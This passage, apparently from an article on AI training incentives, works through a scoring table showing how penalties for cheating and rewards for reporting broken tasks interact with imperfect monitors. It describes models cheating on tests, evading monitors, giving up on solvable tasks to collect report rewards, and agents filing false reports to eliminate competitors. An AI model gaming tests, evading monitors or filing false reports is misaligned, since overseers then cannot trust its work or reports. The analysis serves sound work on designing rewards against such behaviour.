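Developers may need both reinforcement and punishment, as a simple scoring example suggests. Suppose a task is impossible, passing its tests earns 1 point, and a monitor detects every cheat.

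| Training rewards | Cheating | Failing silently | Reporting the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Passing, with a penalty for cheating | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Passing and reporting | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Passing and reporting, with a penalty for cheating | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The penalty alone makes cheating the worst choice, but it gives the model no reason to report the problem instead of failing silently. The reward alone makes reporting better than silence, but cheating still scores highest. A developer could raise the reward for reporting above 1, but then the model would score higher by reporting a problem than by solving it. With both the penalty and the smaller reward, reporting is the best choice.

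Real monitors miss some cheats. If a monitor detects a share d of them, cheating earns 1 − 2d on average. When the alternatives earn nothing, the monitor has to detect more than half of the cheats to make cheating the worse choice. When reporting earns 0.5, that threshold falls to a quarter. A reward for reporting could therefore make a weaker monitor good enough, at least until the model learns to evade it.

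The reward would also create a new way to cheat. If every report earned 0.5, a model would do better to report a task as broken whenever its chance of solving it was below 50%, much as a reward for abstaining can make a model give up on questions it could answer. The grader should reward only true reports, which requires a record of which tasks are broken. Developers could create one by breaking some tasks on purpose. In Gomez's experiment nearly every report was accurate, but the models had nothing to gain from a false one. She cites work by Ye and Steinhardt in which AI agents filed false reports to eliminate their competitors.
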